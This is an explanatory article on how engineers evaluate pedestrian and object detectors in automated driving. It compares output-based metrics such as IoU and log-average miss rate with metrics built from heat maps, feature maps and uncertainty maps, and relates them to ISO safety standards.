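# Safety metrics for automotive perception networks built on saliency, feature and uncertainty maps

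## What are safety metrics built on a network's internals?

Safety metrics built on a network's internals are scores that engineers compute from what happens inside a deep neural network as it makes a prediction, for instance from the image regions that influenced the prediction or from an estimate of how uncertain the network is. Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use these networks to find pedestrians, other vehicles and free road in data from cameras and from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers usually judge such a network by its output, counting how often its predictions match the labels people have given to images. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) proposed metrics based on internals as a separate category in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (DNN stands for deep neural network, HAD for highly automated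 driving). They hoped that such scores would provide statistical evidence in the argument that a car is safe.

### From pixels to boxes

A deep neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in data, processes it, applies an activation function and outputs the result, which other layers can take as input (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*). The output of the last layer is the prediction.

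An image from a car's camera enters the network as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the usual type for this work, the first layer slides a set of small filters across the grid. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map. The numbers in it, called activations, are high where the filter's pattern occurs (a vertical edge, say) and low elsewhere. A layer can easily have a hundred feature maps, one for each of its channels. The next layer runs its own filters over these maps, so deeper layers respond to larger patterns made up of simpler ones, such as the outline of a van, a shoe, or a head above shoulders.

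The final layers turn the deepest feature maps into candidate boxes, each with coordinates and a probability for each class of object. These probabilities often come from softmax, a function that scales raw scores to add up to one. The detector might give the woman 0.87 for "pedestrian" and a litter bin behind her 0.41. Ordinary software then drops the candidates below some threshold, removes near-duplicates and passes the remaining boxes to the functions that brake or steer.

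The 0.87 is the confidence score, which an engineer cannot treat as a reliable probability even though it looks like one. Willers and colleagues report that networks trained in the standard way tend to be overconfident, and that networks with one very common activation function can give arbitrarily high probabilities to inputs far from the training data.

Developers train a perception network on labelled images instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They adjust the network's parameters step by step to make the correct labels as probable as possible under its output. Willers and colleagues stress that the network learns only correlations between pixels and boxes, not meaning or cause. If nearly all pedestrians in the training images stand on pavements, the pavement itself may raise the score for "pedestrian", and a test on more images of the same kind would not reveal this.

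Semantic segmentation assigns a class (road, pavement, person, vehicle) to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. This gives the outline of the drivable road, which a rectangle describes badly. The woman becomes a patch of "person" pixels, and if another pedestrian overlaps her in the image, the two patches merge. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) treats both detection and segmentation as dense prediction, meaning that one image yields many outputs spread over its area. It adds that there are far too many possible functions from such inputs to such outputs for anyone to analyse exhaustively.

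### Heat maps, feature maps and uncertainty maps

A heat map, or saliency map, is an image-sized map of how much each region influenced a given prediction. For the woman by the van, the high values might lie on her head and shoulders or on the edge of the van. High values on the van would worry an engineer even though the box is correct.

Feature maps need no extra computation because the network already produces them, but they are hard to interpret. The activations at one position, taken across all channels of a layer, form a point in a vector space called the layer's latent space. Researchers search that space for concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "head" or "leg".

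An uncertainty map estimates how uncertain the network's prediction is for each pixel or object. One way to compute it is to run the same image through the network several times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measure how much the predictions vary.

Each of these maps describes a single image, and someone has to look at it. A metric condenses thousands of maps into one number, such as the share of detected pedestrians for whom most of the saliency lies on the person rather than the background.

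### Why car makers want more than a test score

Willers and colleagues criticize the usual test scores for two reasons. First, the scores average over everything in the test set, regardless of how much each error matters for safety. For an automatic emergency brake in a car travelling at 30 km/h, missing a pedestrian 500 metres away will very likely make no difference to anyone's safety, yet common metrics count that miss the same as one right in front of the bumper. Second, under statistical learning theory, a test result carries over to the road only if the training data, test data and data on the road are independent samples from the same distribution. This condition is hard to meet in practice for rare dangerous situations, because encountering enough of them by chance would take an impossible number of driving hours.

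Safety engineering in the car industry developed to deal with a different problem, parts that break. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) opens the ISO 26262 series, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and sets requirements at four levels of strictness, from A to D. In one of its examples, a system compares the readings of two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5 °C or more, it treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state.

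That way of thinking doesn't catch a detector that misses the woman by the van, because every chip and line of code may have worked as intended. A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a specification or in technical capability that lead to hazards under certain conditions. ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly among the causes and singles out machine learning as a technology for which such insufficiencies matter. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes unnecessarily.

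Sämann and colleagues objected that the 2019 forerunner considered machine learning only for cars in which a human driver still monitors the system. The 2022 ISO edition extends the scope to all levels of driving automation, and ISO already lists that edition as due for revision.

The 2020 proposal and the standard use different terms to describe the steps by which a hidden weakness makes a car dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate these steps with a stop sign.

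| Step | Sämann and colleagues | ISO, in ISO 21448 | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent weakness | DNN insufficiency | Functional insufficiency | The network is brittle against manipulated inputs |
| Input that exposes it | Triggering event | Triggering condition | Someone has placed an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the network, in the scene |
| Wrong output | Error | Output insufficiency | The network misses the sign |
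| Effect on the vehicle | Failure | Hazardous behaviour | The car does not stop |

ISO 26262 also uses the words "error" and "failure". In that standard, a fault can show up as an error, which can cause a failure, according to *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the software vendor Ansys. Sämann and colleagues replace the fault in this older chain with an insufficiency.

Not every perception error leads to harm. A network may mistake an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, so the car still stops. It may also miss a pedestrian in one frame but detect them in the next, and tracking software can fill in the missed detection.

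Much of the appeal of looking inside the network is that insufficiencies, the first link of the chain, are latent. Sämann and colleagues say they are hard to measure because they become visible only on the data that trigger them, so a test reveals a weakness only if the test set happens to contain a trigger. Their example is a pedestrian detector that relies on only some parts of the body. It could score perfectly on a test set full of unobstructed people but would miss a person on the road when a parked car hid the parts it relies on. An expert who studied the heat maps could notice the problem before the detector missed anyone.

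The operational design domain is the set of conditions developers design a driving system for, such as motorways in daylight, up to a given speed and without snow. Abrecht and colleagues point out that descriptions of a domain are always coarse. They can include weather, road types and traffic participants, but no one can specify the distribution of the domain's pixels. The domain also changes over time. When electric scooters arrived, many detection datasets had no examples of them, and a detector would generally have classed their riders as pedestrians.

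The safety case, or assurance case, is the document in which everything has to come together. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. It has recently gained legal weight. On 24 June 2026 the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a safety-case approach is at their core. Manufacturers have to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds, that it drives at least as well as a competent human. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs from March 2026 notes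 that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. (The rules leave out assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.)

If a regulator asks for a safety argument rather than a single pass mark, the argument can include evidence about a network's internals, but someone still has to show that this evidence has any value.

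### The proposal of 2020

Sämann and colleagues start from the weaknesses. They sort them into five insufficiencies:

- Lack of generalization: accuracy drops when the data differ in distribution from the training data. A network trained on European-looking cities does worse in Asia, and a new camera lens or mounting angle can have a similar effect.
- Lack of robustness: accuracy drops when something disturbs the input, such as dust, raindrops or squashed insects on the lens, or an adversarial sticker.
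- Lack of explainability: nobody can rigorously establish which features of the input were relevant to a prediction, or which rules led to it.
- Lack of plausibility: the output contains things that cannot be right, such as pedestrians of impossible size or in physically impossible places. Wrong predictions with high confidence also belong here.
- Lack of efficiency: the network needs too much time, memory or computing power. This matters for safety because a car's hardware is limited, and a bulky network leaves less room for a redundant second one.

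They claim that these five cover the field comprehensively, but they offer little argument for this, and the items are not all of one kind. A raindrop can trigger a lack of robustness and so cause a missed pedestrian, but it is hard to see what input would trigger a lack of explainability. Willers and colleagues distinguish safety concerns that directly cause a functional insufficiency from those that are black-box characteristics and make safety hard to assess. Internal metrics are clearly useful against the second kind. It is less clear whether they also help against the first, which a safety case must address too.

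Sämann and colleagues divide the causes into inherited and acquired, by analogy with nature and nurture. Inherited causes lie in the principles of present-day AI, and they accept these as given. Acquired causes arise during development, from the choice of data and network design through to training and postprocessing. Engineers can address these with "safety mechanisms" such as training on manipulated images, recalibrating confidence scores or monitoring the network during driving. Sämann and colleagues want to use metrics to measure whether a mechanism worked, to select network designs and to provide statistical evidence for the safety case.

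They distinguish four groups of evaluation metric, mainly by their inputs and purpose. Prediction quality metrics compare the network's predictions with labels. A typical one is intersection over union, the overlap of a predicted and a labelled area divided by their combined area. Efficiency metrics measure running time, memory use, and the number of operations and parameters. Data metrics assess how completely and densely the datasets cover the operational design domain, how accurate the labels are, and how realistic any synthetic images look. The three engineers knew of no solid method for measuring coverage.

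Sämann and colleagues define safety metrics as metrics whose calculation relies on the internal structure of the network, unlike prediction quality metrics. Their examples are heat maps, interpretations of feature maps and uncertainty maps. Safety metrics are meant to complement prediction quality metrics and to "allow statistically valid statements about key safety aspects of DNNs". Sämann and colleagues say these metrics have hardly been researched, especially to the extent and quality that the automotive industry requires.

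This definition combines where a number comes from with what it can be used to prove, and the two need not go together. Sämann and colleagues don't explain why a score from a heat map should support a statistically valid statement, or what would make a statement valid. The name is also confusing. A score that counts only missed pedestrians within braking distance is plainly about safety, but it falls under prediction quality because it compares predictions with labels. The terms "output metric" and "internal metric" are clearer. They divide metrics in the same way, by where the number comes from, and leave open whether the number has any bearing on safety.

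Willers and colleagues, who worked in the same publicly funded German project, KI Absicherung, were more cautious in the same year. They call heat maps and similar tools gray-box methods. In their view, these methods cannot enable an analytical evaluation of safety and must themselves be shown to be trustworthy, but they can contribute to a safety case, for instance by making a test result more meaningful. Willers and colleagues also say that, for indicators in general, there is often no analytical way to find the threshold above which a network counts as safe, so an engineer may learn that 93% of heat maps lie on the pedestrian and still not know whether that is enough.

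Sämann and colleagues therefore published a research programme, with no formulas or experiments. They left concrete safety metrics to future work, along with the link between each mechanism and the insufficiency it should reduce, and warned industry not to take the paper for a complete and valid strategy. Their claim needs testing in two stages. The first is to test whether scores from each kind of map track the errors that a network makes. The second is to test whether a sample of such scores supports any conclusion about how the network will behave on the road.

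## How do they differ from measures of output quality?

An output metric compares the network's prediction for each test image with the label people have given that image, then averages or adds up the results. It uses no other information about the network, so two networks that make the same predictions on the test images get the same score, even if one recognizes people by their outline and the other by the pavement they stand on.

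An internal metric also uses other inputs, such as activations, gradients (how much the output would change if a pixel or an activation changed slightly), or the results of the repeated random passes behind an uncertainty map. An engineer needs no labels to measure how much repeated predictions differ, but needs ordinary bounding boxes to check whether they differ more when the network is wrong. Measuring how much of a heat map lies on a pedestrian requires the pedestrian's outline, and for concepts such as "leg" it requires the outlines of body parts.

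### Overlaps, misses and false alarms

For a predicted box A and a labelled box B, intersection over union is

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

The intersection over union (IoU) of a predicted box and a labelled box is 0 if they do not overlap and 1 if they coincide. TU Delft, which runs the EuroCity Persons benchmark for pedestrian detection, counts a person as detected if a predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with the label. Each label can match only one box, so a second box on the same person is a false positive. A labelled person without a matching box is a false negative, or miss.

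All these counts depend on the confidence threshold *c* below which the software discards boxes. With TP for correctly detected people and FN for misses, the miss rate is

MR(c) = FN(c) / (TP(c) + FN(c)).

A detector that finds 900 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians has a miss rate of 10%. Lowering the detection threshold usually finds more pedestrians but also produces more false positives, so a miss rate means little without the number of false positives per image.

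The log-average miss rate combines the two. It uses nine reference values for false positives per image, from 0.01 to 1, equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. For each value, the evaluator picks the threshold that comes closest without exceeding it and reads off the miss rate there. The final score is

LAMR = exp[(1/9) · Σ ln MR(cᵢ)],

which is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates.

The score also depends heavily on which people are included. Researchers usually report it for a "reasonable" subset. In CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for the Cityscapes street images, this subset contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. On TU Delft's leaderboard, the top-ranked detector for "reasonable" daytime cases misses 4.2% of people by this measure, but 21.6% of occluded people.

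### A lower overlap can be safer

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) uses a drawing to show that a higher IoU does not always mean a safer box. For a numerical example, suppose the label is 60 pixels wide and 180 pixels high. Box A has the right height but covers only the left 40 pixels of the width. Box B measures 100 by 240 pixels and contains the whole label. The IoU is 7,200/10,800 = 0.67 for A and 10,800/24,000 = 0.45 for B.

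Suppose a detector could draw either of two boxes around a pedestrian. Box A leaves out a third of the person, while box B covers the whole person but is more than twice the size of the correct box. At the usual intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5, A is a correct detection, while B counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false positive. But if the path planner treats everything outside the box as free road, it could steer the car into the part of the person that A leaves out, which B would prevent.

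The example assumes a planner that keeps no distance from the boxes. A wide enough margin would make A safe too, so whether a given IoU is good enough depends on the planner, which IoU does not take into account. Cheng et al. instead propose that a detection is safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. They enlarge every predicted box by the largest width and height factors that any box in the training data would have needed (1.9 and 1.2 in their example), then use a formal proof to examine what must hold for this to work on the road.

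Their rule is not enough on its own, because a box that filled the entire image would pass and the car would never move. It also needs a measure for oversized boxes, much as the miss rate needs a count of false positives. Even so, it fixes the fault in the drawing using only predictions and labels.

### Which pedestrians count

Willers and colleagues complained that common metrics treat distant misses like near ones. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, addresses this by sorting pedestrians by distance and visibility. He derives the distance limits from a simplified braking calculation:

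d = 2 m + 4 m + ⌈v² / (2μg)⌉ + ⌈v · 0.4 s⌉.

The 2 metres are an added margin, and the 4 metres are the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. The third term is the braking distance at speed *v*, with a friction coefficient μ of 0.3 and gravitational acceleration *g*. The last term is how far the car travels while the system processes the image. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole metre.

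Feifel gives 24 metres for 30 km/h and 48 metres for 50 km/h. People up to 24 metres away form the foreground, those between 24 and 48 metres the background, and anyone farther away the far background. However, his stated parameters produce 22 and 45 metres. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025, first presented at a workshop in 2022) reports 22 metres for 30 km/h, using the same values.

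The choice of friction coefficient matters more than this discrepancy. A value of 0.3 suits a slippery road. With 0.7, roughly the value for dry asphalt, the first limit falls to 16 metres. The foreground is also an odd choice of zone for assessing emergency braking, because Feifel describes it as the area in which a car at 30 km/h can no longer stop in time. On his assumptions, braking alone comes too late if the detector first finds someone 15 metres ahead. The bands are best taken as a convention for giving near pedestrians priority.

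Within each band, Feifel separates clearly visible people from those hidden behind objects or other people. The 500 Cityscapes validation images contain 2,939 pedestrians, of whom 656 are in the foreground. Only 416 of those 656 are clearly visible.

Feifel also distinguishes between types of false positive. Some boxes are centred on a real person but have the wrong size, or overlap a person without matching well enough. In these cases the car has still detected that someone is there. The rest are ghost detections, which are unrelated to any pedestrian and could make the car brake unnecessarily. Feifel's filtered miss rate counts misses only within a chosen group of people. In its ghost-detection version, the nine reference values refer to ghost detections per image instead of all false positives.

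He tested four detectors that differ in the part that extracts feature maps from the image:

| Feature extractor | Standard log-average miss rate, "reasonable" subset | Filtered ghost-detection measure, clearly visible foreground | Same measure, clearly visible background |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 10.9% | 1.56% | 3.18% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 10.6% | 2.30% | 2.97% |
| MDLA | 9.6% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
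| HRNet | 8.8% | 0.13% | 2.57% |

MDLA does better than FPN-ResNet-50 on the standard score, but FPN-ResNet-50 is clearly ahead on the foreground measure. Feifel and colleagues attribute this discrepancy mainly to background pedestrians dominating the "reasonable" subset.

In the table, this reversal rests on a gap of 1.05 percentage points, or roughly four people out of 416, between one trained network of each kind. The workshop paper offers better evidence, because Feifel and colleagues trained each design eleven times from different random starting values. On the ghost-detection measure for the foreground, FPN-ResNet-50 averaged 1.9% (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.5) and MDLA averaged 2.8% (2.5 to 3.1), so the reversal does not look like a chance result of a single training run. However, these intervals cover only the randomness of training, not the choice of test images. When Feifel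 and colleagues counted all false positives, the two designs were nearly equal in the foreground, at 4.5% and 4.7%. The advantage of FPN-ResNet-50 therefore depends on treating ghost detections as the false positives that matter.

HRNet wins every column, so the table does not show that the standard score is useless. Its average miss rate of 0.13% needs some caution, though, because missing one person out of 416 already gives 0.24%. HRNet must therefore have missed nobody at one or more of the nine thresholds. Zero has no logarithm, so the software has to substitute a tiny number to compute the geometric mean. If that number were 10⁻¹⁰, eight miss rates of 1% and one of zero would average 0.13%. When miss rates are very small, their geometric mean can depend more on the substituted number than on the detector.

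Feifel then retrained the networks and used the new measures to choose which saved state of each network to keep. The foreground figure fell from 2.61% to 1.16% for MDLA and from 1.56% to 0.82% for FPN-ResNet-50. Both networks got slightly worse in the background. He chose and scored the networks on the same validation images, so the new figures are probably too favourable, but they suggest that part of the original problem came from selecting networks by the wrong score.

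Averaging over nine thresholds also hides how a network performs at the single threshold a car uses. Feifel and colleagues looked for the highest threshold at which each of their 44 networks missed the fewest foreground pedestrians. Seven networks still missed at least one of these pedestrians at a threshold of 0.01. At the best achievable foreground miss rate, the lowest rate of ghost detections was 0.48 per image, or about one in every two images, from an FPN-ResNet-50 network. The standard miss rate did not show how many ghost detections occurred at that threshold.

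### Other ways to weight errors by danger

Distance is a crude guide to danger because someone 20 metres away may be walking along the pavement or stepping into the road. Time to collision takes movement into account by estimating how long it would be until two road users met if they carried on as they are. In *Towards safety aware pedestrian detection in autonomous systems* (2022), this simple measure was enough to identify potentially dangerous encounters in which camera-based detection failed, even after tracking. Two networks with comparable performance on ordinary measures differed significantly in the number of such encounters.

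Errors also differ by type. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposes a weighted confusion table. Mistaking a pedestrian for background gets the heaviest penalty, followed by mistaking a vehicle for background and then a pedestrian for a vehicle. Mistaking background for a pedestrian gets a light penalty. The penalties are given as one to four plus signs, and engineers have to turn these into numbers themselves. This is difficult because the ranking of two networks can depend on whether a missed pedestrian counts as ten false alarms or a thousand.

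Semantic segmentation needs a different treatment, since a single wrong pixel hardly ever matters. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, calculate that with their example camera one pixel covers about 0.93 cm at a distance of 50 metres. Their method has three steps:

1. Disregard errors outside a critical region of the image, such as the area around the car's planned path.
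2. Disregard errors on the border between two objects if the network has merely picked the class on the other side. The planner's safety margin should absorb these.
3. Slide a square window over the image and report "unsafe" if the share of wrong pixels in it reaches a set limit. With a limit of 20%, eight wrong pixels in a 5 × 5 window (32%) are too many.

In the third step, checking a single window size isn't enough, because a pattern can pass with a small window and fail with a larger one. In one of their examples, the densest 2 × 2 window has one wrong pixel in four, but the densest 3 × 3 window has four in nine. To avoid trying every size, they use the total number of errors to rule out large windows. If an image has 10,000 wrong pixels and the limit is 50%, no window of 142 × 142 pixels or more can reach it.

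The most direct approach measures how a perception error changes the car's plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a metric that scores three-dimensional detections by their influence on the planner. Even people without expertise agreed with it significantly more often than with existing detection metrics. The drawback, as *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) makes clear, is that the score depends on the particular planner used. Engineers have to verify that planner first, and they can compare scores only if the same planner produced them. They may also need to re-evaluate a detector whenever the planner changes.

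All of these are safety-weighted output metrics. Some need extra information, such as distances, speeds or a working planner, but none requires data from inside the perception network. They fix much of what is wrong with IoU and the ordinary miss rate, using quantities with a plain physical meaning. An engineer who only wants scores to account for danger therefore does not need heat maps.

Cheng, Knoll and Liao call their output-based scores "safety metrics", but Sämann and colleagues reserve that term for internal metrics. Evidence that one kind works is therefore not evidence that the other does.

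### What remains for internal metrics

Suppose a detector finds all 416 clearly visible people in Feifel's foreground. No output metric on those images can show whether it relied on their heads and shoulders or on the pavement. The first thing an internal metric might add is the reason for a correct detection.

Output metrics can also help here. An engineer who suspects that the pavement affects detection can edit it out of the images and measure the miss rate again. Sämann and colleagues recommend altering test data in this way to examine robustness and generalization. But the engineer has to suspect the pavement first, and an internal metric such as a heat map may prompt that suspicion. Output metrics on the edited images can then confirm or refute it and measure how much harm the weakness does.

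The other possible gain is a signal where no label exists. While the car is moving, the miss rate for the current image is unknown because someone must first label a recording of it, but the network's uncertainty is available immediately. Ordinary software can also flag a box that implies a pedestrian four metres tall, or one that vanishes for a single frame. To add useful information, an uncertainty estimate has to catch errors that these checks miss. Engineers also need labelled data beforehand to find out whether errors are more common when uncertainty is high.

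| Metric | What it needs besides the image | What it measures | When engineers can compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, miss rate, log-average miss rate | Predictions and ordinary labels | Agreement with the labels | Development, testing |
| Filtered miss rate | The same, plus distances and object masks | Misses among near, clearly visible people | Development, testing |
| Weighted confusion | Predicted and labelled classes, penalties | Errors weighted by severity | Development, testing |
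| Planner-based score | Detections, labelled objects, a planner | Effect of errors on the planned path | Development, testing |
| Softmax entropy | Class probabilities, no labels | How evenly the network spreads its confidence | Development, testing, driving |
| Variation over repeated random passes | Control over the network's units, no labels | How much predictions differ between passes | Development, testing, and driving if computing time allows |
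| Share of a heat map on the object | A heat map and an object mask | Whether the influential regions lie on the object | Development, testing |
| Separation of body-part concepts | Activations and body-part labels | How distinctly the latent space represents body parts | Development, testing |

### Where the boundary runs

Softmax entropy does not fit neatly on either side. If the network assigns probability pₖ to class *k*, the entropy is

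H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

With just two classes, pedestrian and background, a pedestrian probability of 0.87 gives a softmax entropy of 0.56 bits, and a probability of 0.41 gives 0.98 bits, close to the maximum of 1. The calculation uses only the output layer's values. When describing the weaknesses of softmax confidence, Sämann and colleagues treat it as part of the network's output, but they list uncertainty maps among the metrics that rely on internal structure, so a map of softmax entropy fits both categories.

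Some heat maps can be made without access to the network's internals. The 2018 paper by Cheng and colleagues uses occlusion, which covers a small patch of the image, runs the network again, records the probability it now gives to the original class, and repeats this with the patch in other places. Places where the probability drops sharply are important to the prediction. The method takes many queries, and it needs a label only when the finished map is compared with the object's outline.

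Even the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels depends only on how the network maps inputs to outputs. Two networks that gave identical scores for every possible image would have identical gradients, however different their layers were. One could estimate the gradient without access to the network's parameters by changing each input value slightly and measuring how the score changes. For a Cityscapes image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels with three colour values each, this would take more than six million runs, whereas with the parameters one can compute the gradient in a single backward pass.

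Other metrics depend on the network's internals. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways could differ in their feature maps, the arrangement of their latent spaces, and the effect of switching off random units. Feifel's "assurance metrics" include both kinds, since one is computed from the latent space while another only compares predicted body parts with labelled ones.

"Internal" covers two kinds of access. A car maker that buys a sealed detector from a supplier can compute softmax entropy if the detector reports its class probabilities, and can produce occlusion maps if it can feed the detector altered images. To compute anything based on feature maps, it needs the supplier to give it access to the network's internal layers.

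## What do heat-map metrics measure, and how far can they be trusted?

The score from a heat-map metric depends on the network, the method used to draw the map and the rule that turns the map into a number. To learn about the network from the score, an engineer has to know how much the drawing method and the rule affect it.

### How engineers make a heat map

Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, needs a small change for detectors because they output many boxes instead of one probability. For each patch position, Cheng and colleagues (2018) map the highest probability for the correct class among all boxes that overlap the labelled box well, so low values mark the important places. Suppose the detector gives a woman on the pavement a probability of 0.87. If that drops to 0.35 with a patch over her head but only to 0.86 with a patch over a shop window, her head mattered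 far more to the detection than the window.

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, needs only one pass forward and one backward through the network. It usually starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. As Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, all methods of this family add the feature maps together with a weight for each, and they differ in how they choose the weights. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient:

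αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

Here y is the network's score for the class before softmax, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of feature map *k* at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The heat map is

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j)).

Suppose one feature map is active on heads, with a weight of 0.5, and another is active on kerbs, with a weight of −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the heat is 0.5 · 4 − 0.2 · 1 = 1.8. Where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6 and the formula sets it to zero, so the map doesn't show evidence against "pedestrian". The map is also coarse. If the last feature maps are 32 times smaller than the image in each direction, a pedestrian 50 pixels tall spans fewer than two cells, too few to separate the head from the legs.

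Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output and divides the score among the units of each earlier layer. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) use it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. The relevance of unit *i* is

Rᵢ = Σₗ (zᵢₗ / Σₘ zₘₗ) · Rₗ, with zᵢₗ = aᵢ · w⁺ᵢₗ,

where *l* runs over the units of the next layer, aᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, and w⁺ᵢₗ is the weight of the connection, with negative weights set to zero. If a unit with relevance 0.9 receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier units, they get 0.6 and 0.3. Repeating this down to the pixels gives an ordinary heat map, and stopping earlier gives one for an internal layer.

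### One map for each detected object

A street scene can contain a dozen pedestrians, and an engineer usually wants to know why the detector found one of them. D-RISE makes a separate map for each detection. Florez-Zela (2026) applies it to pedestrians in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (XAI stands for explainable AI):

1. Choose a detection with box b₀ and cut out the area around it, about three times the box in each direction.
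2. Hide random parts of this crop with an 8 × 8 grid of cells, each visible with probability 0.5.
3. Run the detector and record f = max IoU(b, b₀) · s over all boxes *b* that it labels as people, where *s* is the confidence of each box.
4. Repeat this with 2,000 masks, then add up the masks, each weighted by its value of *f*.

A pixel is hot if the detector tends to find this pedestrian when that pixel is visible. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 contributes their product, 0.72, while a box that does not overlap the pedestrian contributes nothing. Florez-Zela uses five independent sets of masks, so the detector runs 10,000 times per pedestrian. That is acceptable for an offline audit, but a heat map meant to warn of failures in a moving car has to come from a faster method.

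Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) describe several later methods in *EIVE*. ODAM adapts Grad-CAM's gradient approach to individual bounding boxes. D-HSIC uses a statistical measure of dependence to make masking more efficient. VPS searches for a small set of regions that support a detection, and for input features that lead to failed detections.

Xiang and colleagues designed their own method for detection transformers. These networks have a fixed set of vectors called object queries. Each query gathers information from positions in the image through cross-attention, then becomes one candidate box. The cross-attention weights show how much each position contributed to the query. The method finds the query behind a given box and merges its attention maps from several layers. An arithmetic average preserves regions that matter in only some layers, while a geometric average favours regions that matter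 in all of them. For example, if a position has weights of 0.5 and 0 in two layers, the arithmetic mean is 0.25 but the geometric mean is 0.

This method needs no gradients or masks, and Xiang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of slower methods on three datasets, including Cityscapes. But an attention weight shows where information came from, not how much the detection would change without it. They acknowledge earlier findings that raw attention often fails to reflect the true basis of a decision. They also offer a training method that pushes the network towards concentrated attention. A compact map is then partly a result of that training, so it is weaker evidence of what the network would have relied on otherwise.

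### From a map to a number

Cheng and colleagues define two scores on an occlusion map. Each pixel of the map stands for one position of a patch that covers part of the image. A pixel is hot if covering that position lowers the predicted probability below a chosen threshold. In their example, 30 pixels overlap a pedestrian's body. Nine pixels are hot, five at the head and four outside the body.

Interpretation precision is the share of hot pixels that lie on the object, here 5 of 9, or 56%. Occlusion sensitivity is the share of the object's pixels that are hot, here 5 of 30, or 17%.

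| Score | Low value suggests | High value suggests | Suggested response to a bad value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation precision | The network relies on the surroundings | The influential regions lie on the object | Test the object in other surroundings and add such images to the training data |
| Occlusion sensitivity | The network may still find a partly hidden object | Many small obstructions could cause a miss | Add images of partly hidden objects to the training data |

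An engineer would therefore like the first value to be high and the second low, and 17% looks fairly good. The location of the hot region still matters, and Cheng and colleagues recommend testing whether the detector can find people whose heads are hidden if the head is hot in most images.

Both scores depend on the threshold and the patch size. A detector so robust that no patch pushes its probability below the threshold has an occlusion sensitivity of zero, but its interpretation precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Small patches can also miss evidence the network uses if other evidence can substitute for it. If a detector can recognize a person by either the head or the legs, covering only one leaves the other, so neither becomes hot. The detector could still miss a person whose legs are hidden by a van and whose head is hidden by a sign. A low occlusion sensitivity is therefore little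 evidence that a detector can handle obstructions larger than the patch.

Other overlap scores don't need a threshold for hot pixels. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues describe one that takes the N hottest pixels, where N is the number of pixels in the object, and calculates the share that lie on the object. Another divides the heat on the object by all the heat in the map, so a map with 70 of its 100 units of heat on the pedestrian scores 0.7. The pointing game is a cruder score that reports the share of images in which the hottest point lies on the object. The image of the pedestrian with nine hot pixels would count towards that share only if the hottest of the nine was one of the five on the body. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes a heat-map method for vision transformers, uses a variant of the pointing game.

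All of these metrics need a comparison with chance. A pedestrian's box fills about a ninth of each crop that Florez-Zela uses, so a point placed at random would land in it about 11% of the time. If the box filled half the crop, the figure would be 50%. A significance test can check whether the heat on the object exceeds what chance would produce, but not whether the map correctly describes the network.

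Luque-Cerpa and colleagues point out that overlap scores assume the network bases its decision on the object. An accurate heat map gets a low score if the network relies on the pavement instead, and so does an inaccurate heat map of a network that relies on the object. High scores are also ambiguous, because a method that highlights every prominent object would score well even if the network ignored the object being detected.

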